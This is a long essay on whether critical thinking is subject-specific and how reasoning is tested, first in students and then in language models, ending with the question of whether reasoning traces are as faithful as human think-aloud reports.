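In 1989 Ennis tried to clear up the dispute by distinguishing three versions of the idea that critical thinking is subject-specific. The domain version is a claim about psychology. It holds that people need background knowledge to think well in a domain, and that they seldom transfer what they learn in one domain to another unless they practise in several and their teachers aim at transfer. The epistemological version holds that what counts as a good reason differs from field to field. The conceptual version is McPeck's claim that the idea of a general thinking skill makes no sense. Ennis found valuable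 insights in the domain and epistemological versions, but thought the words "domain", "field" and "subject", which all three versions relied on, were too vague. It's unclear, for example, whether a cardiologist who retrains as a psychiatrist has changed fields.

The domain version itself joins two claims that can come apart, so it's easier to weigh the evidence if we sort the dispute as follows:

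- **The knowledge claim:** nobody can reason well about a subject without knowing something about it.
- **The standards claim:** what makes reasoning good differs between fields.
- **The transfer claim:** training in one field does not improve reasoning in another.

Someone could accept that reasoning well about a subject requires knowledge of it, but reject the claim that reasoning skills don't transfer between subjects. A psychologist who understands control groups may know too little about farming to design a crop trial, but after a month of reading about soil and weather she might design a better one than a farmer would.

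The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham is the best-known defender of the claim that good reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject. In a 2007 article, republished by the education website Reading Rockets, he argues that thinking processes are intertwined with what one is thinking about. A student who is reminded often enough to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that he should, but he can't do it if he knows little about the issue. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Is Critical Thinking a General Talent?* gives the example of someone who knows no optics and sees a pencil standing in a glass of water. The pencil looks bent, so the person could reasonably conclude that water bends pencils.

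Hardly anyone disputes the knowledge claim in this form. Lai calls background knowledge necessary but not sufficient for critical thought in a subject, which leaves room for a general skill. Willingham himself says in *How to teach critical thinking* that teaching it explicitly brings benefits, and that the evidence comes from several subjects.

McPeck also claimed that standards of good thinking differ by field. He took his criteria from each field of study and said that Ennis took his from informal logic. McPeck's claim has some merit. A mathematician won't accept a billion confirming cases as proof that a statement holds for all numbers, but a doctor can't wait for that kind of proof before treating a patient. Ennis replied that fields also share many concepts. The doctor and the mathematician may also agree about logic and differ only in how much certainty their work requires.

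### What professors value

One way to investigate the standards claim is to ask people in different fields what they look for. *Analytical Reasoning Skills Involved in Graduate Study* (Powers and Enright, 1986) surveyed graduate teachers of chemistry, computer science, education, English, engineering and psychology. The 255 respondents rated how important analytical skills were for success, how serious reasoning errors were, and how much particular incidents had affected their opinion of a student's ability.

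Teachers in all six fields valued some of the same skills, and Liu and colleagues highlight reasoning with incomplete information as an example. Computer science teachers rated knowing the rules of formal logic highly, but teachers in the other fields did not. The skills fell into five groups, such as evaluating arguments, defining problems and generating alternative explanations, and their importance varied by field.

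The survey gives modest support to both sides, but it records teachers' opinions about which skills are important. An English professor who gives formal logic a low rating may still object to a contradiction in an essay on Milton. Powers and Enright warned that their five groups describe how teachers perceive skills and are not "factors of the mind". Teachers may rate two skills as equally important even if students who are good at one are often bad at the other.

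A later study by the same researchers, *Validating the GRE Analytical Ability Measure Against Faculty Ratings of Analytical Reasoning* (Enright and Powers, 1990), compared students' scores on the GRE, a general admissions test for American graduate schools, with teachers' ratings of their analytical skills. On average, the ratings correlated more strongly with verbal scores than with analytical scores. The analytical questions may not have tested what teachers in each field meant by analysis. But Enright and Powers suggest that verbal skill may have influenced the ratings, in which case some teachers were partly rewarding students for expressing themselves well.

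People in the same institution may mean different things by critical thinking. *Do we teach critical thinking?* (Sullivan, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) examined three professional schools and found no explicit shared understanding of the term across them. Teachers defined it by processes such as analysing, whereas students defined it in terms of viewpoints and biases. The professions may have different standards, or they may use different words for the same standards, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

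### Does training transfer?

The transfer claim is the easiest of the three to test, and early results favoured it. At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike trained people on one task and tested them on a similar one. Practice in estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape helped little with rectangles of another. He concluded that training the mind means developing thousands of separate capacities, which weakened the case for teaching Latin in schools to strengthen reasoning.

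The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a college student who practised memorising strings of digits for more than a year and went from recalling about seven digits to over 70. He knew a great many running times and learned to group the digits into them, so he remembered 3591 as a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. His memory had not improved in general, because when the researchers gave him letters, he could again remember only about seven.

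The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that shows how much content matters even in a problem of pure logic. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", you must turn over A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Few people get this right, but most do well on a problem with the same logical form, in which they have to check that every receipt for more than $20 has a signature on the back. They see at once that they should turn over the large receipts and the unsigned ones.

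Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, thought psychologists had drawn too strong a conclusion from such results. They pointed to an experiment that replaced the letters and numbers with an abstract rule about permission: to take action A, you must first satisfy precondition P. About 60% of people solved this version, compared with 20% for the original cards, even though it described no familiar situation. People seemed to have a general rule for permissions that they could apply to any content. A course in formal logic did not improve performance on such problems, but brief training in the idea of an obligation did. In other experiments, short and fairly abstract lessons on the law of large numbers improved people's reasoning about everyday events. Lessons that used one kind of event helped people reason about other kinds just as much.

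Their own study, published in 1988, examined how two years of graduate school affect reasoning. They tested first-year students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested 77 law, 87 medical, 24 psychology and 18 chemistry students at the start of their third year. The questions were about science or everyday life and required little specialist knowledge. One asked why the leading baseball batter two weeks into the season always has an average that nobody has kept up for a whole season. The answer is that a hot start is partly luck. Another described a mayor who credited his police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and asked which fact would most weaken the claim. The best answer was that crime had fallen 18% in the two nearest comparable cities.

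Psychology students improved a great deal on these statistical and methodological questions, and medical students also clearly improved. Law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. On if-then problems like Wason's, law, medical and psychology students improved and chemistry students did not, though the differences between fields were not statistically significant.

Lehman and his colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and separated the branches of psychology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for admissions test scores.

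| | Social science psychologists | Natural science psychologists | Chemists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (first year, third year) | 17, 15 | 8, 9 | 31, 25 |
| Statistics and methods | 40.5 → 64.2 | 47.4 → 36.1 | 29.0 → 33.8 |
| If-then problems | 32.7 → 51.6 | 53.3 → 36.1 | 39.3 → 31.3 |
| Verbal reasoning | 51.2 → 55.6 | 42.4 → 45.7 | 50.4 → 51.1 |

The drops among the natural science psychologists are probably noise, because they come from comparing eight people with nine different people. The gain among the social scientists is harder to dismiss, because it repeats the Michigan result. Lehman and colleagues suggest that both kinds of psychologist learn statistics, but that those who study personality or child development constantly apply it to ordinary human behaviour. If so, that practice is close to what Ennis had said transfer requires.

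Students chose their own fields, so the study isn't a true experiment, and people drawn to psychology might have improved anyway. Practice with the test is a less likely explanation, since medical and law students who took it twice within a short period did no better the second time. The results count against the strong form of the transfer claim. They also count against the idea that any demanding subject trains a general power of reasoning, because two years of chemistry or law had no measurable effect on statistical thinking. Students transferred a set of particular rules, which fits Kuncel's account. The study does not test the knowledge claim, since the questions assumed almost no specialist knowledge.

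Later work suggests caution about what transfers. Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, also taught people the law of large numbers and found that they reasoned more analytically about everyday problems, but the training eliminated bias only in their written justifications. This matters for grading written reasoning, because a course can apparently improve the reasons people give more than the judgements they make.

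McPeck would not have agreed that any of this settled the matter. He compared himself and Ennis to a Freudian and a behaviourist judging whether a patient is cured. The Freudian asks whether the patient still feels troubled, the behaviourist asks whether the behaviour has stopped, and no neutral test can decide between them. McPeck saw critical thinking as "engaging in activity with reflective scepticism", and he thought no single test could measure it. When one study found that philosophy courses had no significant effect on Watson-Glaser scores, he likened the attempt to measuring sweetness with a yardstick.

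He was right that a test presupposes a definition. But he also cited psychologists' experiments on deduction and transfer to support his own view, so he can't easily count experiments as evidence only when transfer fails.

### What happens when schools teach it

Ennis also classified the ways of teaching critical thinking. A general course teaches the principles separately from school subjects. Infusion teaches them explicitly within a subject. In immersion, which McPeck favoured, students think hard about the subject, but the teacher doesn't state any general principles. A mixed approach combines a separate course with infusion or immersion.

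Philip Abrami and colleagues used this scheme in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (2008), a meta-analysis of 117 studies with 20,698 participants. On average, teaching raised scores by 0.34 of a standard deviation. The gain was 0.94 for mixed courses, 0.54 for infusion, 0.38 for general courses and only 0.09 for immersion. The teaching approach may not explain the gap between mixed and immersion courses, because different researchers ran them, with different students and tests. The results are therefore weaker evidence against McPeck than they first appear. In a second meta-analysis in 2015, with 341 effects and stricter rules about study design, the average gain was 0.30. Mixed courses again did best, but the difference between approaches was no longer statistically significant.

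The choice of test also matters. An immersion course in biology might make students better at thinking about biology, which a test about everyday arguments would miss. In one experiment, 143 first-year students in an introductory physics course received either ordinary teaching or one of two versions redesigned to develop critical thinking. Students in the redesigned courses scored higher than the others on a test of critical thinking in physics, but not on a general one. The meta-analyses show that teaching can raise scores, but cast doubt on whether immersion alone raises scores on general tests. They do not show that a student who gained on a general test will reason better in a courtroom or a laboratory.

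### The same three claims about language models

Language models' broad knowledge most weakens the claim that reasoning well depends on knowing the subject. Medicine takes years to learn, so a law student who knows little of it can't reason well about a diagnosis, however good her logic is. A language model has trained on text from nearly every field, and it can usually supply the optics that explains the bent pencil, along with the tax law and the pharmacology. Lack of background knowledge is therefore a weaker reason to expect a model that reasons well in one subject to fail in another. It still applies to some extent, because a model may lack recent findings, a hospital's local rules or facts that nobody has written down.

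Broad knowledge doesn't make the standards of different fields the same, and it doesn't show that a model trained to reason in one field will reason better in others. That requires evidence about the models themselves, and the most readily available is the general factor in their benchmark scores. Kearns found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, partly because of their size. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) also found one dominant dimension. A smaller second dimension distinguished models that were relatively good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

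However, a general factor is not evidence of transfer, because developers usually improve many abilities at once by adding more data of every kind. Scores would then rise together even if training on each subject helped only with that subject.

Training experiments test transfer more directly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Reinforcement learning produced gains that generalised well beyond mathematics, while fine-tuning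 often made the model worse at other things. Transfer depended on how the model learned as well as what it learned, which recalls the two groups of psychologists at UCLA.

Whether training in one area helps in another also depends on the area being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 92,000 problems from six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved easily with training in other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the training included problems of the same kind. The researchers attribute this to the models' initial training, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three areas. If that is right, training in other areas helps partly by getting a model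 to use what it already knows, so good reasoning would still depend partly on knowledge of the subject.

Both studies used fairly small models. The largest companies rarely publish what they train their models on, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a leading model reasons well about contracts because it trained on mathematics or because it also trained on contracts.

Content can also affect a model's logic, as it does for people with Wason's cards. The argument "All mammals can fly; whales are mammals; so whales can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but people often reject such arguments because the conclusion is absurd. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested models on simple inferences, arguments of this kind and Wason's puzzle. Like people, the models were more accurate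 when what they knew about the world supported the logically correct answer. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside the networks and found that the internal patterns for "valid" and "plausible" were closely aligned. Pushing a model's activity towards "plausible" made it more likely to judge an argument valid, and separating the two patterns reduced the influence of content.

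Changes that should make no difference can matter too. Kearns cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores considerably. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on short problems like these. But if a model's logic depends partly on content, testing it on one kind of content is a poor way to predict how it will handle another.

### From mathematics traces to law and medicine

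Suppose graders find 95% of the steps correct in a model's mathematics traces, and a hospital wants to know how well the model will diagnose patients. The score is good evidence about similar mathematics, and some evidence about operations that diagnosis shares with mathematics, such as calculating a dose. Given the general factor, it is also weak evidence that the model will diagnose better than one that scored 60%. It gives no reason to expect 95% of the steps in a diagnosis to be correct. Few steps in a diagnosis follow from the previous one with certainty, and the model has to weigh conflicting symptoms and decide which test is worth ordering. To learn how well the model does that, the hospital needs traces from medical cases, scored separately.

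The claim that good reasoning depends on subject knowledge also applies to the grader. A trace might argue that the parties have no contract because a contract requires a signature and they never signed anything. The conclusion follows from the premises, and a layperson may well pass it. A lawyer would reject the premise about signatures, knowing that spoken agreements are often binding in many legal systems. A grader who checks only whether each step follows from the last can miss false premises that sound right, which account for many of the worst mistakes in law and medicine.

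A qualification in the field may not be enough either. In the Michigan study, two years of law school did not improve students' statistical reasoning, yet legal arguments sometimes depend on statistics. Suppose a trace contains the argument that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from the crime scene, that one person in 10,000 would match by chance, and that the probability of innocence is therefore one in 10,000. In a city of a million people, about 100 innocent residents would match. If there is no other evidence against the suspect, he is far more likely to be one of them than the culprit. Whoever assigns graders should look at the kinds of steps the traces contain. This trace would need both a lawyer and a statistician, because a lawyer might miss the statistical error and a statistician might miss an error about whether the sample is admissible.

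## Does a correct answer show good reasoning?

Graders who understand both law and statistics are scarce and expensive. Multiple-choice tests and answer-only scoring of models don't need them. These methods work almost as well as expert grading if good reasoning nearly always leads to the right answer and bad reasoning to a wrong one. Education researchers have studied how far this is true of people, and two of them designed a test with the problem in mind.

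### What each format can show

A multiple-choice item shows which option a person preferred. If the wrong options attract people who make particular mistakes, a right answer is also some evidence that the person avoided those mistakes. Each item takes only about a minute, so a test can cover many skills. Ennis says in *Investigating and Assessing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests* that the format tends to miss value judgements, which a test can't fairly mark wrong, and creative work such as forming hypotheses and planning experiments. Choosing an explanation from a list doesn't show that a person would have thought of it.

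An essay shows which reasons a student can produce without help, and a grader can give credit for a good defence of an unexpected answer. But an essay also tests writing skill, and a student may leave out an objection because she ran out of time or thought it too obvious to mention.

A performance task comes closer to real work. The test taker might receive crime statistics, a newspaper article and a letter from someone with money at stake, and have to recommend a policy to a mayor. The grader can see whether she compared the sources and recognized which one was unreliable. But she may do well because she happens to know about policing, and an hour-long task leaves little time to test her on anything else.

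### The case for cheap formats

Robert Ennis, who helped write an essay test, put the grading time at six minutes per essay in *Problems in Testing Informal Logic Critical Thinking Reasoning Ability* (1984). At that rate, trained graders would need 500 hours for 5,000 students.

Graders who read written answers may learn little more than they would from machine-scored multiple-choice tests. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 meta-analysis by Rodriguez of 63 studies that compared multiple-choice questions with written-answer questions. When both formats measured the same content, scores correlated about 0.95 on average if the questions had the same wording and 0.92 if they did not. Klein and others found in a 2009 study of college tests that scores on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking and a written one correlated 0.93.

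Klein's figure is a correlation between schools' average scores, which can be much higher than the correlation between individual students' scores. Suppose that differences between schools account for 20% of the variation in students' scores on each test, and differences between students at the same school account for the other 80%. If the two tests correlate 0.93 between schools but only 0.40 among students at the same school, the correlation across all students is 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.40, or about 0.51. A school could then use either test to compare itself with other schools, but a student's result would depend a good deal on which test she took.

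Rodriguez's averages apply to tests of the same content, but critical thinking tests in different formats often differ in content too. A multiple-choice test, for example, is unlikely to include designing an experiment. His studies were also of people, and someone who can pick out the right answer to an algebra problem can usually work it out as well, which is why scores on the two formats are correlated. Developers would have to check whether the same is true of language models.

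### Good thinking with wrong answers, and the reverse

The main objection to multiple choice is that recognising a good answer is a different ability from producing one. In everyday life nobody supplies the options, so Liu and colleagues think questions that require a written answer could better show how people reason outside the exam room.

Multiple choice can also penalise good thinking. Ennis gives an example from the Watson-Glaser test. A court fines Mr Brown the maximum of $500 for keeping his pool hall open after 1 a.m., for the sixth time in a month. The test taker must judge the claim that staying open was to Brown's advantage on some nights, despite the fine. The keyed (correct) answer is "probably true". But a cautious person might suspect that Brown had put his son in charge, or that the fines were a disguised bribe to the town for his licence. That person could reasonably choose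 "insufficient data" and lose the mark because they had thought more about the question than the keyed answer requires.

Ennis found the same problem in his own Cornell test. One item is about whether explorers missing on another planet are dead. Searchers find the sheets and blankets folded neatly in the closets. The answer key counts this as evidence that the explorers did not die, since people don't tidy up in a disaster. A student who believes survivors usually clean up after the dead would disagree. Ennis tried to reduce such problems by asking only which way the evidence points, or which of two statements is more believable. He could not eliminate them, so he decided that a score above 85% on these sections should count as mastery.

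Written answers let a grader see some of these background beliefs, but only if the student mentions them. Written answers also make scores less consistent. Liu and colleagues report a reliability of only 0.43 for the 60-minute written part of the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+). If students took two such parts with different tasks, we would expect their scores to correlate at about 0.43. The typical error in one student's score is about 0.75 standard deviations. The whole test has a reliability of 0.87, largely because of a 30-minute multiple-choice section.

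When a college only wants to know its average score, random errors in individual scores mostly cancel out. But students who gain nothing from a good score may not try, which lowers the average. Liu and colleagues recommend combining formats, with multiple choice for consistency and written tasks for realism. A combined test still doesn't show whether the students who chose the right options had good reasons.

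### How Norris and King checked their test

Stephen Norris and Ruth King, two researchers in Canada, addressed this problem in the early 1980s with their Test on Appraising Observations. It is a multiple-choice test for high school students about when to believe what people report having seen. Their *Observation Ability* (1984) describes their approach.

Norris and King started with 31 principles. One is that observations tend to be more believable than inferences based on them. Twelve concern the observer, who should, for example, be alert and have no conflict of interest. Four concern the conditions, such as having enough time to look, and fourteen concern the report, which is more believable if it does not answer a leading question. They took the principles from court practice, psychological research on eyewitnesses and common sense. They refused to treat ordinary opinion as the standard,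 because most people make mistakes when judging witnesses. Jurors, for instance, rely heavily on a witness's confidence, which has little to do with accuracy.

They then wrote two stories, one about a hiking trip and one about a car accident. Each item gives two statements by people in the story and asks which, if either, is more believable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wrote each item so that exactly one of the principles determined the answer.

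Norris and King interviewed about 100 students to find out how they reached their answers. Each student worked through about a quarter of the items and explained each choice, which gave roughly 25 explanations per item. In one item, Scott points at two birds and calls them swallows. Mary, who was looking the other way, turns, gets a quick glimpse and calls them chickadees. The right answer is to believe Scott, because Mary barely saw the birds. One student chose "neither" because Scott and Mary weren't experts. He had noticed earlier in the test that experts are often more believable, and had turned this into a rule that only experts should be believed. He would get a mark for following this rule on any item where the expert happened to be right, and without the interview his answer would look like good judgement.

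In the next item, Juanita says the birds were sparrows, and Scott gets upset and shouts that he knows what he saw. Norris and King thought Scott's being upset was a reason to doubt him. Another student believed him because he was shouting. The student's poor thinking led to a wrong answer, as it should on a good item.

*Controlling for Background Beliefs When Developing Multiple-Choice Critical Thinking Tests* (Norris, 1988) later described how to turn interviews into numbers. The researcher gives each student one score for the quality of their thinking and another for their answers. If the two scores correlate strongly on an item, a right answer is a good sign of good thinking. If they correlate weakly, the researcher revises the item. Norris and King revised their test several times, until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong answers from poor thinking. The final version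 has 50 items and covers 29 of the 31 principles.

The method would fail if students thought differently when asked to explain their thinking. Norris (1988), in *Informal Reasoning Assessment*, tested this with 343 high school students. One group took a multiple-choice test as usual, while four others explained their thinking, some in response to leading questions. Average answer scores did not differ significantly among the five groups, nor did thinking scores among the four that gave explanations. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but it produced no evidence that the interviews distorted the results.

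About 175 students took the observation test and averaged 49%. Only about a third correctly answered items about leading questions, as you would expect from guessing among three choices. The interviews give a teacher good reason to attribute low scores like these to weak judgement rather than confusing questions.

Other researchers have since adopted the approach. Lopez (2013), in *Determining the Construct Validity of a Critical Thinking Test*, adapted it for a general test for Filipino college students. *What Cognitive Interviewing Reveals about a New Measure of Undergraduate Biology Reasoning* used interviews with 86 students to compare what each said on questions they got right and questions they got wrong. The results suggested that the test measured inference and did not depend on what students already knew about biology.

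### Right answers from unsound solutions

Most AI benchmarks score answers, as the observation test does, but few developers publish a comparable check of every item. One way for a model to earn an undeserved mark is to make two errors that cancel out. Suppose a tank holds 240 litres and is already half full, and a pump adds 8 litres a minute. How long will the pump take to fill it? The tank needs 120 more litres, so the answer is 120 / 8 = 15 minutes. Now suppose a model writes this trace:

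1. The tank holds 240 litres, so the pump must add 240 litres.
2. The pump adds 8 litres every half minute, which is 16 litres a minute.
3. 240 / 16 = 15, so it takes 15 minutes.

The model's solution leaves out the water already in the tank, which doubles the amount to pump, and uses the wrong pump speed, which doubles the rate. The two errors cancel, so the answer of 15 minutes is correct, as is the arithmetic in the last step. If the tank started three-quarters full, the correct answer would be 7.5 minutes, but the same errors would still give 15.

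In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give correct answers with flawed solutions. They recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges graded more than 5,000 solutions that models had written to competition problems. For 112 problems with a definite final answer, the researchers kept only the solutions that got it right, and the judges checked whether the proof was also correct.

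Three of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, had similar scores for final answers. But when the researchers also required a correct proof, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. A developer who checked only the answers would have thought these two models about equally good. The models probably hadn't memorized the answers, because the problems were new in 2025. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the whole collection, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those.

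A model can give a flawed proof and still have reasonable evidence for its answer. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number of knights that can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A model might place 32, fail to fit any more, and answer 32. That is correct, and the failed attempts are reasonable evidence for it, but they don't prove that 33 is impossible. A mathematician would reject the solution, though someone making an everyday decision might accept it. The judges also saw only the finished solutions, and the reasoning traces that preceded them may have been better or worse. Today's best models are much stronger and would very likely produce fewer flawed proofs for these problems.

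*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports much higher rates for three small models. Across 10,734 traces, between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers came with flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. These figures depend on that cut-off. The average was 55% for school mathematics problems and 68% for questions that require more factual knowledge. The relatively strong Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate, and the paper suggests that its longer traces left more room for errors. Because all three models are small, the results don't show how often a leading model is right for the wrong reasons.

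### Memory, patterns and luck

A model can also answer correctly because it has seen the question before. Nwadike and colleagues quote an item from the logical fallacies section of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. It asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which is "appeal to ignorance". A poor logician who had memorised a list of fallacies would get the mark, but a brilliant one who had never heard the term could not work it out.

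Other items require reasoning only the first few times a model sees problems like them. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next problem, while the second may only have to repeat a familiar pattern. If the exact question and its answer were in the training data, the model may be able to recall the answer without even using the pattern. A developer can guard against this by replacing a fixed set of questions with many versions that use different numbers and names. This would also catch the model with the water tank.

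How much all this matters depends on how often a model reasons well and how often bad reasoning gets lucky. Let *s* be the share of attempts in which the reasoning is sound, and *g* the chance that unsound reasoning still leads to the keyed answer. If sound reasoning always leads to the keyed answer, then:

share of correct answers with unsound reasoning = (1 − s) × g / (s + (1 − s) × g)

The table gives some examples.

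| | Three options, blind guess (g = 1/3) | Numerical answer, rarely guessed (g = 0.02) | Usually memorised (g = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons soundly 70% of the time | 12.5% | 0.8% | 27.8% |
| Model reasons soundly 20% of the time | 57.1% | 7.4% | 78.3% |

Correct answers are therefore weakest as evidence of good reasoning on tests that are hard for the model, which are often the tests developers most want to report. Asking for a number instead of offering three options makes a correct answer much stronger evidence, unless the model can remember the number or guess it from a few simple cases.

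A good test writer can also push *g* below the level of blind guessing. A student who trusts whoever shouts loudest will choose Scott instead of picking at random between Scott and Juanita, so he gets no mark.

### When checking the answer is enough

Sometimes only the answer matters. A company that uses a model to read the totals off invoices can test it on a few thousand of its own recent invoices. If 99.9% of the totals are correct, the company has little reason to care how the model found them, as long as future invoices are similar.

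Answers can also be enough for comparing models, if there are many problems, they are new and their answers are hard to guess. The comparison shows which model gets more answers right, but not which one writes better proofs. Gemini and o3 are an example. Formal proofs are an exception, because a computer checks every step of the reasoning as well as the result.

Someone should check the reasoning when people will use the steps as well as the answer. A student who learns from the faulty water tank solution will get the next problem wrong, and a lawyer may have to defend each step of a legal argument to a judge. The reasoning also matters when a developer wants to claim that a model will do well on different problems, since errors that cancel out in one problem may not cancel out in another.

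### A Norris-King check for benchmarks

Norris and King used interviews with some test takers to improve the items. Teachers could then mark the answer sheets with little effort, without interviewing each student. A benchmark developer could likewise use a sample of reasoning traces to improve the items, then grade only the answers.

For each item, the developer would first write down what a sound solution must contain, as Norris and King did when they tied each item to a principle. Weak and strong models would then attempt the item several times. Graders would judge each trace with the final answer removed, so that a correct answer didn't make them more generous. The developer would then compare the graders' verdicts with the models' answers. The invented counts below are for one multiple-choice item, before and after the developer changes its figures and asks for a number instead of offering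 options.

| 100 traces per version | Original: right answer | Original: wrong answer | Revised: right answer | Revised: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | 50 | 5 | 52 | 3 |
| Unsound trace | 30 | 15 | 4 | 41 |

In the original version, soundness and correctness have a correlation of only 0.30, and 30 of the 80 right answers come from unsound traces, probably because models can guess or remember the answer. In the revised version, the correlation is 0.86. If many sound traces in the original had ended in wrong answers, the developer should have suspected the answer key, as Ennis did with the pool hall. The counts are more useful than the correlation alone, which is undefined for an item that every model gets right.

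The check would take a lot of work. A benchmark of 1,000 items would produce 25,000 traces if each item had 25, which is about how many explanations Norris and King had per item. Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 judges took four weeks to grade about a fifth as many solutions. A developer could start with a random sample of items and check the rest only if many in the sample were faulty.

The results would also go out of date. A teacher can expect next year's students to reason much like this year's, but a new model may have trained on the benchmark or learned a shortcut that older models lacked, so the developer would need to repeat at least part of the check for each new generation. The check also depends on the trace being a fair account of how the model reached its answer, just as Norris and King had to trust what students told them.

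## Is a reasoning trace like a person thinking aloud?

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. Their work suggests conditions under which such an account is informative, and we can check whether a reasoning trace meets them.

### When people can report their thinking

Psychologists use verbal reports to study the steps between a question and an answer. In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever is on their mind while they work on a task, and the researcher records and analyses their words. Many psychologists used to dismiss such reports as introspection. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, pointed out that the same psychologists accepted a participant's spoken "yes" or "no" as hard data. They proposed using the contents of short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time, to predict what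 people can report.

One of their examples is multiplying 17 by 45 in your head. You probably hold 315, which is 7 times 45, in mind along the way, and you can report it. But if you add 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, so you have nothing to report about how you got it. Once a skill becomes automatic through practice, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so an expert may be able to report less than a beginner.

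On this account, a verbal report is most informative under four conditions:

- **Attention:** the person attended to the information while doing the task.
- **Timing:** they report it at the time, or immediately afterwards.
- **No added explanation:** they put into words what they are already thinking, without having to justify it.
- **A particular attempt:** they describe what they did on one problem, not how they generally solve such problems.

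The third condition matters because having to give reasons makes people think about things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they do the task. Ericsson and Simon expected ordinary thinking aloud to slow people down a little but not to change the course of their thinking. The fourth matters because someone who has just solved fifty puzzles and is asked how may describe how the puzzles should be solved rather than how they solved them.

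The wording of the question also affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If a researcher asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a participant can say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted remark that she was first trying to get X is much stronger evidence.

### When people get their reasons wrong

Three years earlier, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known example, shoppers chose the best of several pairs of stockings, which were all identical. They chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices by the qualities of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

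Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's attitudes or behaviour. In one, people who had received electric shocks during a learning task agreed to go through it again. Some were told that the research was important, and others only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time and had a weaker physical reaction to the shocks, supposedly because they had justified their decision by persuading themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week before, they said they had held their new opinion all along.

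The shock experiment is weaker evidence than the stocking experiment, because the pain ratings may have been too crude to pick up a real change. To explain all these cases, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people account for their own judgements much as an onlooker would, by naming a plausible cause. People are right about the cause if the real one happens to be plausible and easy to notice. Fabric is a more plausible reason for choosing stockings than their position on a table.

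Ericsson and Simon replied that such studies ask people about information they never attended to, so people have to guess. The shoppers also had to give their reasons afterward, rather than say what they were thinking as they compared the stockings. The stocking study is therefore evidence against asking people why they did something, but not against thinking aloud.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers differently, arguing that sceptics have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the weave and liked the last pair best, without knowing that its position made her like it. Her report would then describe her thinking accurately but leave out some of what influenced it. This distinction is useful, but a shop owner still couldn't learn from her report why she preferred that pair. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We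 Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental research programme had continued its work. That may be one reason the dispute continues.

### Does asking change the thinking?

Asking people to report their thinking can also change it. But in Norris's experiment with 343 high school students, the best evidence on critical thinking tests, students who explained their choices had similar scores to those who took the test normally. Ericsson and Simon's theory might lead us to expect a difference, since leading questions draw attention to things a student would otherwise ignore. Perhaps critical thinking questions already make students consider their reasons, so saying them aloud adds little.

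The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect that teachers would care about. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 69 students. Chance alone would make the average scores of two such groups differ by at least a third of a standard deviation about one time in twenty, and the average course in critical thinking raises scores by about that much. Giving reports did not noticeably change the students' scores, but this does not show that the reports were true.

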